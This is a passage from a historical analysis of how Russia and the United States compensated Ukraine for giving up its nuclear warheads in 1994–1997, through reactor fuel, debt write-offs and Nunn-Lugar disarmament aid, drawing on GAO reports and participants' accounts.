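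These payments do not show when the United States made the deduction. The 1995 deliveries contained 1,124,000 SWU of enrichment, worth $92.3 million at the contract's opening price of $82.10 per SWU. That is almost exactly the amount GAO lists as paid, so GAO seems to have recorded the full value of the deliveries, including any part that the United States had paid in advance. Timbie, who was in a good position to know, writes that Russia repaid the advance through its uranium deliveries.

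However, Timbie gives the advance as $160 million, not $60 million. The most likely explanation is that Timbie's figure includes a second advance of $100 million, which would account for the difference. GAO reported in 1999 that Russia received this advance in October 1996 and that the United States would also credit it against future uranium deliveries.

GAO gives a different purpose for the second advance. Russia agreed in return to stricter checks on the uranium it was selling, including American equipment to detect weapons-grade material and to monitor the blending continuously. GAO does not mention Ukraine when it discusses this advance. Both accounts could be true, because Russia could have agreed to the checks to get the money and then used it to make Ukraine's fuel. The matching total does not prove that it did. If it did, the United States was still lending money for the fuel four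 months after the last warhead had left Ukraine.

The second advance probably took longer to recover. Russia suspended its uranium deliveries for much of 1997 because it could not sell the natural uranium it was due in return. It still delivered enrichment worth $206 million that year, more than twice the advance.

### Why the fuel required inspections

The annex also linked the fuel to IAEA safeguards, the inspections and accounting checks meant to detect any diversion of civilian nuclear material to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Russia could supply nuclear material to a state without nuclear weapons only if the material would be under safeguards there. In 1992, Russia and the other main exporters had adopted a stricter rule that required such a state to accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities, not just on imported fuel. Ukraine had no agreement to accept such safeguards,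 because its power stations had belonged to the Soviet Union, a recognised nuclear power.

The annex set no deadline for a safeguards agreement, and Russia began supplying fuel before there was one. The first shipment arrived by 5 April 1994, but only on 29 June did the IAEA announce that Ukraine had agreed "in principle" to regular inspections. Ukraine signed the agreement on 28 September 1994, and it took effect on 13 January 1995. It applied only to nuclear material in peaceful use, so inspectors did not need access to the warheads still in Ukraine. A second agreement, which Ukraine signed in September 1995 as a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, replaced it in January 1998.

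In practice, safeguards were a condition for a lasting fuel trade but not for the first deliveries. If Russia had insisted on safeguards first, Ukraine would have waited another nine months for its fuel and would almost certainly have stopped sending warheads.

### The stoppage of March 1994

On 4 March 1994, during a visit to Washington, Kravchuk announced that a "whole trainload" of warheads was on its way to Russia. American and Russian officials soon confirmed that the train carried 60. The United States had provided fuel, tyres and jeeps for the convoys that took warheads from the missile base at Pervomaysk to the railway.

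The next day, Kravchuk said in a television interview that he could not be certain of further shipments while Ukraine was in a fuel crisis. Gazprom, the Russian gas company, was threatening to cut its deliveries to Ukraine by three-quarters until it was paid. Kravchuk argued that Ukraine could not carry out any agreement, including the nuclear one, if its factories stopped.

A second train was due to leave on 9 March, but the Ukrainian defence ministry postponed it because the Russian press had published its time and place of departure. On 11 March the ministry suspended all transfers until it had clarified the schedule and routes. The ministry may well have been worried about the leak, but the gas dispute makes it likely that security was not its only reason. The suspension was short, since a second group of 60 warheads had reached Russia by 21 March.

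That day the Ukrainian defence minister, Vitaliy Radetsky, complained that Ukraine had sent 120 warheads and received no fuel. He said Ukraine would reconsider the timetable for the other 1,600 if the fuel did not come. He repeated the complaint the next day at a news conference with William Perry, by then the US secretary of defence. On 5 April Ukraine announced that fuel had arrived and that it planned to resume the transfers with another 60 warheads. The Russian Foreign Ministry later said that a shipment had gone to the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station. Ukraine's third train left around the beginning of May.

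This episode is the best available test of exchanging warheads for fuel in instalments. When Radetsky complained, Ukraine had given up about 6 per cent of its strategic warheads without payment. At half a ton of LEU per warhead, Russia owed Ukraine about $47 million worth of uranium. That was a lot of money for Ukraine in 1994, but a loss it could bear. Its threat to stop sending warheads was believable because nearly all of them were still in Ukraine. Kazakhstan also held back in early 1994. After sending 12 missiles to Russia, it stopped because the two countries could not agree on compensation for the uranium in the warheads.

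If Umanets was right about the missing $60 million, Russia delivered the fuel late partly because the United States had not paid on time. Ukraine could put pressure on Russia by holding back warheads, but Russia could not speed up an American payment. Gazprom's demands could also stop the trains, although the schedules did not cover the gas trade.

### The ten-month mark

In mid-May, Chernomyrdin and Ukraine's acting prime minister, Yefim Zvyagilsky, signed a protocol that shortened the disarmament timetable from seven years to three. Shmarov then said publicly that the last warhead would leave no later than 1997, and sooner if the economy allowed. That deadline was still later than the 1 June 1996 date in Kravchuk's private letter.

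Radetsky spoke that month of sending about 60 warheads a month. At that pace, sending 1,900 warheads would take 32 months, and the last would leave in October 1996, about four months after the private deadline. The table shows the first six shipments, assuming each carried 60 warheads.

| Date of report | Warheads sent so far | Share of 1,900 | Fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March 1994 | 60 | 3% | None |
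| 21 March 1994 | 120 | 6% | None, according to Ukraine |
| 5 April 1994 | 120 | 6% | First delivery announced |
| 4 May 1994 | 180 | 9% | Deliveries under way |
| 29 June 1994 | 240 | 13% | Deliveries under way |
| 1 September 1994 | 300 | 16% | Deliveries under way |
| 4 October 1994 | 360 | 19% | Deliveries under way |

Ukraine therefore passed its target of 200 warheads in June, nearly five months before the mid-November deadline. It also met its other commitment early, reportedly removing the warheads from all 46 of its SS-24 missiles and from up to 30 SS-19s by mid-June. Those missiles had carried as many as 640 warheads, of which at most 240 had gone to Russia by the end of the month. Ukraine still had some 400 detached warheads to bargain with.

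The transfers continued despite political trouble. On 28 June, the Rada voted to debate whether to suspend them because of a dispute with Russia over Crimea, but set no date for doing so. Kuchma, who defeated Kravchuk in the presidential election in July, said Ukraine had to carry out the agreement and that he saw "no other way out".

It is harder to judge whether Russia delivered its 100 tons of LEU on time, because Pifer does not say how much fuel had arrived. He reports minor delays and complaints by each side about the other, but concludes that both appeared to be keeping to the agreement. Even if Russia was on time, its fuel deliveries may have lagged behind Ukraine's warhead transfers by then. At half a ton per warhead, 360 warheads would have entitled Ukraine to 180 tons, so a delivery of exactly 100 would have left Russia owing another 80, worth about $62 million.

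The February agreement let Ukrainian experts monitor the elimination of the strategic warheads in Russia. Pifer does not say which stages they could watch or how close they could get.

### The last warheads and the remaining fuel

After the sixth shipment, Ukraine had about 1,540 warheads left to send in 20 months, or about 77 a month. It had averaged about 50 a month until then, so it had to speed up by about half. It did, and the last warhead reached Russia by 1 June 1996, despite a dispute over debt in May.

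The White House announced that day that no nuclear warheads remained in Ukraine. Its fact sheet, available in Atomic Archive, adds that fuel assemblies "are being delivered according to a schedule agreed to by Russia and Ukraine". Under the annex, the fuel was due "within the same time period" as the warheads. Since Russia was still delivering fuel, either it was late or the two governments had agreed on a longer schedule. The fact sheet's wording suggests a longer schedule, but either way Ukraine had handed over all the warheads before it received full compensation.

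Ukraine still had some protection, since Russia needed American goodwill to sell its uranium and Ukrainian pipelines to export its gas. But both forms of leverage were poorly suited to collecting a late shipment of fuel, and they were less closely tied to the debt than the warheads had been.

### How much fuel did Ukraine receive?

No reliable total is available for the amount or value of the fuel Russia delivered, only a range for what Ukraine was due.

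At half a ton per warhead, the total is 950 tons of LEU, worth about $740 million. A press report from February 1994 implies a larger amount. It said that USEC would buy 50 tons of HEU from the weapons in Ukraine, in addition to the 500 tons already agreed. The American purchase stayed at 500 tons, but if 50 tons was a fair estimate of the HEU in Ukraine's strategic warheads, they contained an average of 26 kilograms each. At the blending ratio planned for the American sale, 50 tons of HEU would make about 1,500 tons of LEU, though Russia would have subtracted its costs from this.

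Officials' round figures are hard to compare with these. Kravchuk told the Rada on 4 February 1994 that Ukraine would receive at least $1 billion, but that figure combined American aid with Russian energy credits. Timbie's $160 million is also a poor measure of the fuel's value. At the American price it would buy only about 205 tons of LEU, roughly a tenth of a ton for each warhead. It makes more sense as the cash Russia needed for the work, since Russia did not have to buy the uranium.

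Ukraine wanted to manufacture its own reactor fuel, and it set up a fund to receive part of the income from electricity generated with the warhead fuel. Oleksandr Gudyma, who chaired the Rada's energy committee, wrote in 2001 that the fund should have received about $800 million but had collected only a fraction of it. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Ukraine Nuclear Fuel Cycle Chronology* (2005) summarises his article. Gudyma blamed the falling value of Ukraine's currency, and the power stations also owed the fund money. The $800 million was a share of electricity income, so it is not an estimate of the fuel's value.

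Gudyma mainly complained that Ukraine depended too heavily on Russia for energy. He does not accuse Russia, in the summary of his article, of failing to deliver the warhead fuel. This is weak evidence that Russia eventually delivered all of it, since he would have had good reason to mention a large shortfall.

Ukraine planned to spend $204–246 million a year on Russian reactor fuel from 2000 to 2002. At that rate, $740 million would have paid for three to three and a half years of fuel. The purchases for 2001 covered all 13 of Ukraine's working reactors, so the compensation deliveries had probably ended by then. Ukraine was paying in cash, and in 2000 it had to pay 35 per cent in advance. In the first five months of that year, two reactors at Zaporizhzhia stood idle for 65 and 49 days, reportedly because the plant had run short of fuel.

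## How was Ukraine paid for tactical warheads it had already given up?

The fuel deliveries covered only the strategic warheads. Russia promised to cancel part of Ukraine's energy debt in return for the tactical warheads, which had all reached Russia by May 1992. The two governments agreed in February 1994 on a range of $400 million to $520 million. They were still arguing about the sum in May 1996, and the accords they signed a year later apparently credited Ukraine with only $200 million.

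### A late claim

In December 1991 the leaders of the former Soviet republics agreed that the tactical warheads would leave Ukraine by 1 July 1992. Yeltsin and Kravchuk signed a further agreement on 18 April 1992. Dubinin writes in the journal Russia in Global Affairs that this agreement covered the procedures for moving warheads to Russia and dismantling them there, and he mentions no payment.

The removal went faster than President Kravchuk realised. In early May 1992 he told reporters that about half the tactical warheads had gone. The next day he said that all of them had, except those of the Black Sea Fleet, whose ownership was in dispute. Pifer suggests that Kravchuk's defence ministry had not kept him informed, or that Russia had taken the warheads without telling Ukrainian officials. Pifer thinks the episode left resentment in Kyiv that made the later talks harder. In *'The Russians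 Worked Fast'*, Shurkhalo (2025) interviewed Oleksandr Skipalskiy, a former head of Ukrainian military intelligence, about the withdrawal.

Ukraine was therefore asking to be paid for warheads it had already delivered, apparently without reserving any right to payment. It could not get them back or slow their removal. But Ukraine could hardly have known what the warheads were worth in the spring of 1992, because nobody had yet put a price on their uranium. The United States and Russia signed the HEU Purchase Agreement nine months after the last tactical warheads left. And if Ukraine had a right to the value of the uranium in warheads on its soil, as American officials believed, it is hard to see why it should lose that right by sending some of them to Russia early.

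A Ukrainian report on the first two rounds of talks, *On a comprehensive solution for a wide range of issues related to strategic nuclear weapons* (1993), lists the tactical warheads among the issues, so Ukraine had raised them well before the London meeting of August 1993. According to the report, Russia was prepared to compensate Ukraine for the nuclear material in the strategic warheads, on its own terms about who controlled them, but considered the question of the tactical warheads closed and refused to discuss it.

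### How Ukraine got a price

Ukraine made progress by linking the tactical warheads to the strategic ones, which it still held. According to Pifer, its negotiators insisted at the Washington talks in January 1994 that there would be no deal without compensation for the tactical uranium. Russia's decision then depended much less on the merits of Ukraine's earlier claim than on whether getting some 1,900 strategic warheads out of Ukraine was worth the cost of that compensation.

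In effect, Ukraine raised the price of the strategic warheads. A debt write-off of $400 million to $520 million added between $210,000 and $275,000 for each of the 1,900 warheads, on top of fuel worth perhaps $390,000 each. Russia might well have refused to pay this much more in fuel or cash, but writing off debt was easier to agree to because Ukraine was not paying it anyway.

However, the link would last only until the last train carrying warheads left Ukraine. Yeltsin's private letter set a mid-May 1994 deadline for agreeing on an amount, when Ukraine would still have most of its warheads.

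### What a write-off costs

Russia probably would not have collected much of Ukraine's gas debt of $1.5 billion to $2 billion, so cancelling it would have cost Russia little.

If Russia expected to recover 25 cents of every dollar Ukraine owed, cancelling $400 million to $520 million of debt would have cost it $100 million to $130 million. If it expected to recover half, the cost would have been $200 million to $260 million. Both rates are assumptions, as nobody in the negotiations is known to have named one.

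Even this could overstate the cost. Suppose Ukraine owes $2 billion but can pay only $500 million, whatever Russia demands. If Russia cancels $450 million, Ukraine still owes $1.55 billion and still pays $500 million, so Russia loses nothing and Ukraine saves no money. The write-off helps Ukraine financially only if it reduces what Ukraine would have paid.

Ukraine still had reasons to want the write-off. A smaller debt gave Russia a slightly weaker case for threats like Gazprom's in March 1994. If Ukraine's economy recovered, it would have to repay more of what it owed, so the write-off could save it money later. By agreeing to a write-off, Russia also accepted that the tactical warheads had been worth something, after a year of refusing to discuss them.

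One practical difficulty was that Ukraine owed most of the debt to Gazprom rather than to the Russian government. To cancel part of it, the government had to compensate Gazprom, take over its claim or make it absorb the loss.

### From a range to a disputed sum

According to Pifer, officials had agreed on a range for the sum within a month of the Moscow signing, but the top of the range was 30 per cent higher than the bottom. On 10 May, four days before the deadline in Yeltsin's letter, the two prime ministers signed an agreement to carry out the January arrangements. Dubinin reports this agreement but does not say that it fixed the sum.

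The sum was still unsettled two years later. In mid-May 1996 Kuchma, by then Ukraine's president, met Chernomyrdin in Moscow after a summit of the Commonwealth of Independent States, a loose association of former Soviet republics. The Jamestown Foundation's *Ukraine May Get Compensation for Tactical Nuclear Warheads*, a news digest from a Washington research group, reports that the two men agreed in principle that Russia would deduct $450 million from Ukraine's energy debt. That sum is close to the middle of the 1994 range. But they signed nothing, and some Ukrainian officials believed that Russia wanted Ukraine to give up its own navy's bases in Sevastopol, the Crimean port that was home to the Black Sea Fleet, in return.

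The two countries had been quarrelling over the fleet all spring. According to FAS, an agreement to divide it collapsed that April when the Russian defence minister, Pavel Grachev, halted the division because of a dispute over where Russia's share would be based. If the Ukrainian officials understood correctly, Russia was now using a promise it had not yet kept to extract a concession on another issue, as Ukraine had done in 1994.

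Ukraine still had a few warheads to bargain with. Pifer writes that the dispute over the write-off threatened to stop the final transfers, but that Kyiv and Moscow resolved it. The last two trains left on 31 May. If they carried the usual 60 warheads each, the uranium was worth about $47 million at half a ton of LEU per warhead, roughly a tenth of the disputed write-off. The warheads' political value was far greater, because Ukraine would not be free of nuclear weapons until the last trainload left.

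Pifer does not explain how the governments resolved the problem. The agreement in principle on $450 million came less than two weeks before the last trains left, so it probably persuaded Ukraine to let them go. If Russia still had not signed anything by then, Ukraine gave up its last warheads in return for an oral promise.

By this time the promised relief also mattered less. The write-off would have covered between a fifth and a third of Ukraine's gas debt in 1993, but only about 11 per cent of its energy debt in 1996, which the Jamestown Foundation put at about $4 billion.

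### The Black Sea Fleet accords

On 28 May 1997 Chernomyrdin and the Ukrainian prime minister, Pavlo Lazarenko, signed accords that divided the Black Sea Fleet and let Russia lease bases in Sevastopol for 20 years. Felgenhauer (1999) writes in *Ukraine, Russia, and the Black Sea Fleet Accords* that Russia would also credit Ukraine with $526 million for part of the fleet and $200 million for "the 1992 transfer of Ukraine's nuclear arsenal to Russia", reducing a debt of about $3 billion. The strategic warheads did not start leaving until 1994, so the 1992 transfer can only have involved the tactical ones.

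There is some doubt about this description because the Jamestown Foundation's *Ukrainian Parliament Ratifies Black Sea Fleet Agreements* gives the same two amounts but treats both as payment for fleet assets. Felgenhauer's explanation is more specific, and it fits a claim that Russia is known to have accepted. The accords probably included $200 million for the tactical warheads, but this is not certain without the text of the financial agreement.

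The sums can be compared by working out how much HEU each would buy at the American price of about $23,800 a kilogram.

| Date | Sum | Status | HEU per warhead, if 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1994 | $400–520 million | Range agreed by officials | 7–9 kg |
| May 1996 | $450 million | Agreed in principle, unsigned | 8 kg |
| May 1997 | $200 million | Credited in the fleet accords, according to Felgenhauer | 3 kg |

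The estimate for the strategic warheads was about 16 kilograms, twice the figure for 1994. The difference does not prove that Russia underpaid, because tactical warheads may have contained less HEU and their number is uncertain. Dubinin gives a total of about 5,000 warheads moved from Ukraine, about 2,000 of them strategic. That implies about 3,000 tactical warheads, and using that number would lower the figures in the table by a sixth.

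None of these accounts explains why the sum fell from $450 million to $200 million. Russia may have written off the other $250 million before the fleet accords. The total debt did fall from about $4 billion in the 1996 report to about $3 billion in Felgenhauer's account, but the two figures may not cover the same debts.

Ukraine may instead have accepted less because its position had weakened. It had no warheads left to withhold after June 1996, and it was negotiating over the warheads, ships and bases together. In such a package, the price of any one item can be fairly arbitrary. The Los Angeles Times' *Russia, Ukraine Report Agreement on Black Sea Fleet* cites a report that Russia had offered rent of $72 million a year while Ukraine wanted $453 million. They settled on $97.75 million a year, or nearly $2 billion over 20 years. Compared with that total, a difference of $250 million for the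 warheads was a modest concession, and Ukraine also got Russia to accept that Sevastopol and Crimea were Ukrainian.

This second explanation seems somewhat more likely, because it doesn't require an earlier write-off that is missing from the accounts. But the evidence is thin. If this explanation is right, Ukraine received less than half of what Chernomyrdin had agreed to a year earlier.

Ukraine also waited a long time. Kuchma did not send the accords to the Rada until August 1998, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russian Naval Force Levels in Ukraine Codified*, and the deputies ratified them in 1999 by 250 votes to 63. By then the tactical warheads had been in Russia for almost seven years.

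### Why Russia wanted secrecy

Russia kept the promise private because it feared similar claims from other former Soviet republics. Based on the 1994 range and the American count of 2,500 warheads, Russia was paying Ukraine $160,000 to $208,000 per warhead. At that rate, paying other republics would have cost Russia another $160 million to $208 million for every thousand warheads.

The other republics that had given up tactical warheads had less leverage than Ukraine. Most had no strategic warheads, so they had nothing to hold back once the tactical ones were gone. But an open payment to Ukraine would have given them a good excuse to complain about unequal treatment, and some might have stopped paying part of their debts to Russia.

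The secrecy lasted long enough for the three presidents to sign the Trilateral Statement and for most of the warheads to be moved. Russian and Ukrainian news agencies were reporting the $450 million by May 1996, before the last strategic warheads had left Ukraine.

### Belarus and Kazakhstan

Belarus and Kazakhstan had a better claim to compensation than the other republics because the Trilateral Statement, as printed in the Public Papers of the Presidents, named them too, though it did not specify an amount or form of payment. Neither Pifer nor Dubinin records what the two countries received, so it is unclear whether Russia paid them.

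Pifer writes that Kazakhstan had 104 SS-18 missiles, each able to carry up to ten warheads, and about 40 bombers. At Ukraine's illustrative rate of half a ton of LEU per warhead, 1,040 missile warheads would have earned Kazakhstan 520 tons of LEU, worth about $405 million. Belarus had 81 single-warhead missiles, which at the same rate would have earned it about 40 tons, worth about $32 million. These figures exclude bomber weapons and tactical warheads.

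Kazakhstan had enough warheads to bargain with, and it did so by halting its shipments in early 1994. It had sent 44 missiles by the end of the year. Presumably the two governments had reached some understanding, though Kazakhstan may have resumed shipments for other reasons.

Belarus was in a weaker bargaining position than Ukraine. It had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the summer of 1993 without holding out for payment, and hardly anyone in Moscow or the West expected it to keep its missiles. Russia also could not have paid Belarus in fuel assemblies, as it paid Ukraine, because Belarus had no power reactors to use them in. Belarus would have had to sell them in a market where even Russia had trouble finding buyers. Debt relief, cash or cheaper gas would have made more sense.

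### Was debt relief a good way to pay?

Debt relief was probably the only form of payment for Ukraine's tactical warheads that Russia and Ukraine could have agreed on in January 1994. Russia had no cash to spare and had refused to supply more fuel. Writing off debt required no American advance or nuclear inspections, and it was easier to keep secret than a shipment to a power station.

The debt relief was much harder to value than the fuel assemblies, which Ukraine could count as they arrived and load into reactors. A promise to cancel $450 million of debt might be worth that much or almost nothing, depending on how much Ukraine would otherwise have paid. Ukraine also kept running up new debts, so it could receive all the promised relief and still owe more than before.

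The lack of a schedule made matters worse. Fuel deliveries had monthly deadlines, so Ukraine could soon tell when Russia was late. The private promise only required the two governments to agree on a sum, and until they signed an agreement, either could reopen the question or add a condition. Ukraine would have been better protected if Russia had cancelled a fixed amount of debt with each trainload of strategic warheads. Spread over 32 trains, $450 million would have come to about $14 million a train.

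Under the 1997 accords, Ukraine was paying off its remaining fleet-related debt by offsetting it each year against the rent for the Russian bases in Crimea. The offsets stopped in early 2015, after Russia had denounced the agreements. A Ukrainian finance ministry official quoted in Interfax-Ukraine's *No instrument to repay Ukraine's debt tied to Black Sea fleet to Russia* said that the debt was still on the books but that Ukraine had no means of servicing it. The $200 million was less exposed to a breakdown in cooperation because it was a fixed credit and did not depend on Russia continuing to rent the bases.

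## What did American assistance add?

Russia compensated Ukraine for the uranium in its warheads by supplying fuel and cancelling debt. Later accounts often add together three other kinds of American funding, none of which was payment for the warheads. The United States advanced Russia $60 million against later uranium deliveries, gave Ukraine Nunn-Lugar assistance to dismantle missiles, silos and bombers, and promised Ukraine economic aid to support its move to a market economy.

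### Paying the cost of disarmament

The uranium in Ukraine's warheads could be sold, but its missile silos were mostly an expense. Ukraine had to remove toxic fuel from the missiles, destroy the silos and find homes for the officers who had served in them. Pifer lists who would pay for this as one of four questions Kyiv wanted answered before it gave up the weapons.

In October 1994, GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* reported that American officials planned to cover over 70 per cent of the estimated cost of dismantling Ukraine's delivery systems. They had set aside $185 million for the work, so the total cost was probably about $260 million. Without American help, Ukraine would have had to spend the equivalent of more than a third of its compensation in reactor fuel, which was estimated at $740 million.

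Compensation for the uranium left Ukraine richer than if it had given up the warheads for nothing. Nunn-Lugar assistance mainly offset the cost of dismantling, so even if the United States had paid the entire bill, Ukraine would only have broken even on that work. Ukraine still gained something from the assistance, because many of the missiles would have reached the end of their service life by the late 1990s and required disposal anyway.

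Ukraine's economy was shrinking and its gas bills were unpaid, so the government could not easily find money for cranes and diesel. Ashton Carter, the US assistant defence secretary responsible for non-proliferation, told a congressional hearing that the Ukrainians had wanted to be sure of help before they took on the job, according to a transcript held by the National Security Archive.

Housing demobilised officers could have cost more than dismantling the missiles. Ukrainian law required the state to house these officers, and GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) puts the need at 6,000 homes. The United States planned to provide 428 for $30 million, or about $70,000 each. At that price, all 6,000 would have cost $420 million. The American projects were expensive partly because they were meant to create a new housing industry, and ordinary Ukrainian builders could presumably have done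 the work for less. But Ukrainian officials told GAO that they could not afford the homes and that dismantling might slow down without them.

The United States had planned $273 million of projects in Ukraine by June 1994, but about a third of this was for purposes other than giving up weapons, such as nuclear reactor safety, export controls and a centre to employ weapons scientists. The largest of these items was $40 million for defence conversion, or helping arms factories make civilian goods. A converted factory could be an asset to Ukraine, so this part of the programme was closer to economic aid.

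Kravchuk wanted more American assistance. In a National Security Council memorandum, *Ukraine's Ideas on Nunn-Lugar Assistance*, Gottemoeller (1994) told her superiors to expect him to raise defence conversion with Clinton that week, along with the SS-24s and space launches. According to a White House briefing paper in the National Security Archive, the United States had offered $30 million for conversion that year, but the law restricted such spending.

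### The conditions

In November 1992 Sam Nunn, one of the two senators behind the programme, said after meeting Kravchuk that the United States would cover Ukraine's dismantling costs. His colleague Richard Lugar said this was not foreign aid but "clearly a security issue" (Los Angeles Times, 1992). The money came from the Pentagon's budget, and according to FAS the president had to certify each year that the recipient countries still qualified.

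At first the United States would not start spending in Ukraine until the Rada had ratified the treaties, so deputies were being asked to approve disarmament before they could be sure who would pay for it. In June 1993 the United States relaxed this condition and said it was ready to begin once missiles were being deactivated. The government could start deactivating missiles without waiting for the Rada, so Ukraine could now get help while the deputies were still arguing.

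An umbrella agreement followed on 25 October 1993, setting the general terms for later agreements on individual projects. In Kyiv that day, Christopher announced $330 million in new aid, which officials described to the Los Angeles Times (1993) as a kind of sweetener. Kravchuk warned him that the Rada might not agree, and asked for billions of dollars and help defending Ukraine against Russia in return for further steps.

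Ukraine was also responsible for some of the delay. According to GAO, Ukraine took nearly a year to sign the agreement on dismantling missiles and bombers, which held up the first $135 million. Ukraine may have seen little reason to hurry while the money still depended on a vote in the Rada, but that does not explain the delay after June 1993. The two governments concluded the detailed agreements in December.

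### Two promises of $350 million

The minimum of $175 million in the Trilateral Statement of January 1994 was almost certainly the $177 million that the United States had already committed under the October agreement, not new money.

Clinton and Kravchuk met in Washington on 4 March. The Clinton administration's *Joint Statement on Development of U.S.-Ukrainian Friendship and Partnership* (1994) says the United States intended to add $175 million to the $177 million, for a total of about $350 million in Nunn-Lugar assistance. It would provide $100 million of the new money in the 1994 fiscal year, which ended that September, and seek the other $75 million for 1995. The United States also promised up to $350 million in economic aid for fiscal year 1994, which brought the two promises to about $700 million.

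Perry visited Ukraine later that month, and the press reported another $100 million for disarmament. This must have been the $100 million that Clinton had already promised, because the Los Angeles Times' *Disputes Lurk Behind Ukraine Aid Package* (1994) still gives a total of $350 million. The United States announced a further $200 million in November 1994, the month of Kuchma's state visit.

The economic aid was linked to the nuclear agreement politically, but not by any schedule. The March statement covers the aid alongside dismantling and security assurances, but links it to economic reforms and cooperation with the International Monetary Fund, not to the transfer of warheads. Pifer writes that disarmament opened the way to a broader relationship, and that by the end of the 1990s Ukraine was among the largest recipients of American aid. In the long run, the aid may have been worth more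 to Ukraine than the fuel. Ukraine would probably have received less of it without the agreement, but it is hard to say how much less.

In 1994 the economic aid was small compared with what Ukraine needed. In November, the Los Angeles Times' *Ukraine President to Press U.S. on Disarmament Aid* reported that the Ukrainian government needed $1.5 billion to pay for energy imports from Russia and Turkmenistan, and more money to support a new currency.

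### Money promised and money spent

The Pentagon first planned a project and notified Congress. It then obligated the money, usually by signing a contract, and disbursed it when the bill arrived. The table totals GAO's entries for Ukraine at two dates. The 1994 plans and the 1995 notifications to Congress are slightly different measures but close enough to compare.

| Nunn-Lugar assistance to Ukraine | June 1994 | May 1995 |
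|---|---|---|
| Planned, or notified to Congress | $273 million | $324 million |
| Obligated | $12 million | $158 million |
| Disbursed | $0.03 million | $25 million |

By late June 1994, when Ukraine had sent Russia 240 warheads, the Pentagon had therefore paid out about $30,000 on its projects there. The Moscow Times' *U.S. Envoys in Kiev* quotes Kuchma complaining that Ukraine "has not received a single kopek". This was a slight exaggeration, since The Moscow Times' *Kuchma* reports him saying that Ukraine had received $6 million of the promised $350 million. In November Shmarov, by then defence minister, put the amount at no more than $5 million in equipment.

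These complaints were largely justified, and American officials conceded to the Los Angeles Times that spending had lagged. They brought illustrated briefing books to Kyiv to show what they had ordered. Bohdan Havrylyshyn, an adviser to Kuchma, was unimpressed by the pictures of electric drills, which he said "you can buy in any hardware store".

Some of the delay came from how Congress had provided the money. For the first two years, the Pentagon had to transfer the funds from its other programmes by a deadline. It missed the deadline for $212 million of the money for the four former Soviet states. GAO also found that Ukraine had not responded to proposed dates for technical meetings on some of the smaller projects, so the Pentagon could not order the equipment.

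Disbursements also make the programme look slower than it was, because contractors often did the work long before the Pentagon paid for it. On 1 March 1995, GAO found that contractors had done $52.5 million of work on dismantling in Ukraine, six times what the Pentagon had paid for it and about a quarter of the $205 million then intended for dismantling. Ukraine had sent Russia about 40 per cent of its warheads by April, so it was still ahead of the American-funded work, but by much less than the payments alone would suggest.

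The comparison is also a little unfair to the United States, since much of the dismantling was supposed to come after the warheads left. Ukraine did not eliminate its last missile silo until 2001. Late equipment usually left an empty silo standing for a few more months, which was less serious than the fuel shortage a late shipment could cause at a power station. The equipment delays did mainly political damage. Ian Brzezinski, an adviser to the Rada, told the Los Angeles Times that the programme had become a principal source of disillusionment with America's commitment to Ukraine.

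The earliest deliveries were cheap but useful. Besides the fuel and vehicles for the warhead convoys, the Pentagon sent cranes, truck batteries and power saws at Ukraine's emergency request. Russian officials told GAO that they had used American armoured blankets to protect 600 strategic warheads on their way out of Ukraine. The blankets were counted as aid to Russia, so they do not appear in Ukraine's totals.

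GAO concluded that Ukraine's dismantling appeared to depend on American aid. Ukraine lacked the industry to do the work alone, and its officials said they could not continue without help. Russia, by contrast, had eliminated more than 400 launchers before the first American dismantling equipment arrived there.

### Equipment or cash?

Ukrainians also objected to the form of the assistance. The Pentagon provided goods and services instead of money, and American companies were to make most of the goods. Tetiana Jakheeva, who served on the Rada's disarmament commission, told the Los Angeles Times that the aid would be spent "on the needs of American industries". She said that Ukraine could make many of the items itself and that sending a cheque would be cheaper.

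Carter replied that some of the money would be spent in Ukraine. Another Pentagon official doubted it would be much, because the Ukrainians had named very few items when the Americans asked what they could produce. Shmarov accepted that the United States could decide how to spend its taxpayers' money, but thought Ukrainian products could account for up to half of the spending.

Cash would have been worth more to Ukraine than American goods, because the country could have bought cheaper local goods and kept its own factories busy. But a government that could not pay for gas would have been tempted to spend the cash on something else. Congress required the Pentagon to ensure that recipients used the aid as intended, which was easier to check with equipment than with money. The Pentagon later made at least one exception, giving the Ukrainian defence ministry a $10.3 million cash grant to help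 remove the last warheads and eliminate SS-19 missiles.

Ukrainian firms got some of the work. One won the contract to design the plant that would remove fuel from the SS-19s. Another, Hartron, which made missile guidance systems, stood to benefit from a $5 million US grant to develop control systems for nuclear power stations, but the grant went to its American partner.

The sharpest dispute was over the SS-19s' fuel. The 130 missiles used about 2,000 tons of heptyl, a toxic and explosive liquid. Washington wanted to burn it in new incinerators, while Kyiv wanted equipment to turn it into saleable chemicals, such as an ingredient for shampoo. The Americans objected that reprocessing was experimental and would not pay for itself. But incineration was also experimental, and a test in Arkansas in December 1993 had reportedly melted the incinerator's nozzles. Russia also rejected the American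 method for its own missile fuel, so Ukraine was probably not objecting only to get a free chemical plant.

### Did Washington pay half a billion dollars for the warheads?

Smith and Talmazan's *Ukraine once gave up 5,000 nukes*, an NBC News article about the 2018 naval clash between Russia and Ukraine, says that Washington "paid half a billion dollars" for Ukraine to pass the weapons to Russia, but gives no source for the figure. It is higher than the Nunn-Lugar assistance promised by March 1994, which was about $350 million, and lower than the $700 million total that included economic aid.

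The figure of around $500 million most likely covers Nunn-Lugar assistance to Ukraine over a longer period. The Pentagon had notified Congress of $324 million by May 1995 and was asking for at least $30 million more for dismantling, with six years of work on the silos still to come. A final total of around $500 million is therefore believable, but this is an inference. Adding the $330 million that Christopher announced in October 1993 to the $175 million added the following March also gives $505 million, though the first sum probably included economic aid.

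American money helped transport the strategic warheads and paid for much of the dismantling of the missiles that had carried them. It did not buy the removal of all 5,000 warheads, because more than half were tactical warheads that had left Ukraine before the United States had any Nunn-Lugar agreement with Kyiv.

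## Did payment secure Ukraine's cooperation?

Payment was probably necessary for the January 1994 agreement, but it was not sufficient. Russia had offered reactor fuel for the uranium a year earlier, and Ukraine still kept its strategic warheads. By the time Kravchuk signed, the United States had joined the talks, and Ukraine had obtained debt relief for the tactical warheads, written promises about its security, and the prospect of a wider relationship with Washington. It is easier to show that payment kept the warheads moving after the signing than that it persuaded Ukraine to sign.

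### Four explanations

Participants and historians have offered four main reasons for Ukraine's agreement, and most of them accept more than one.

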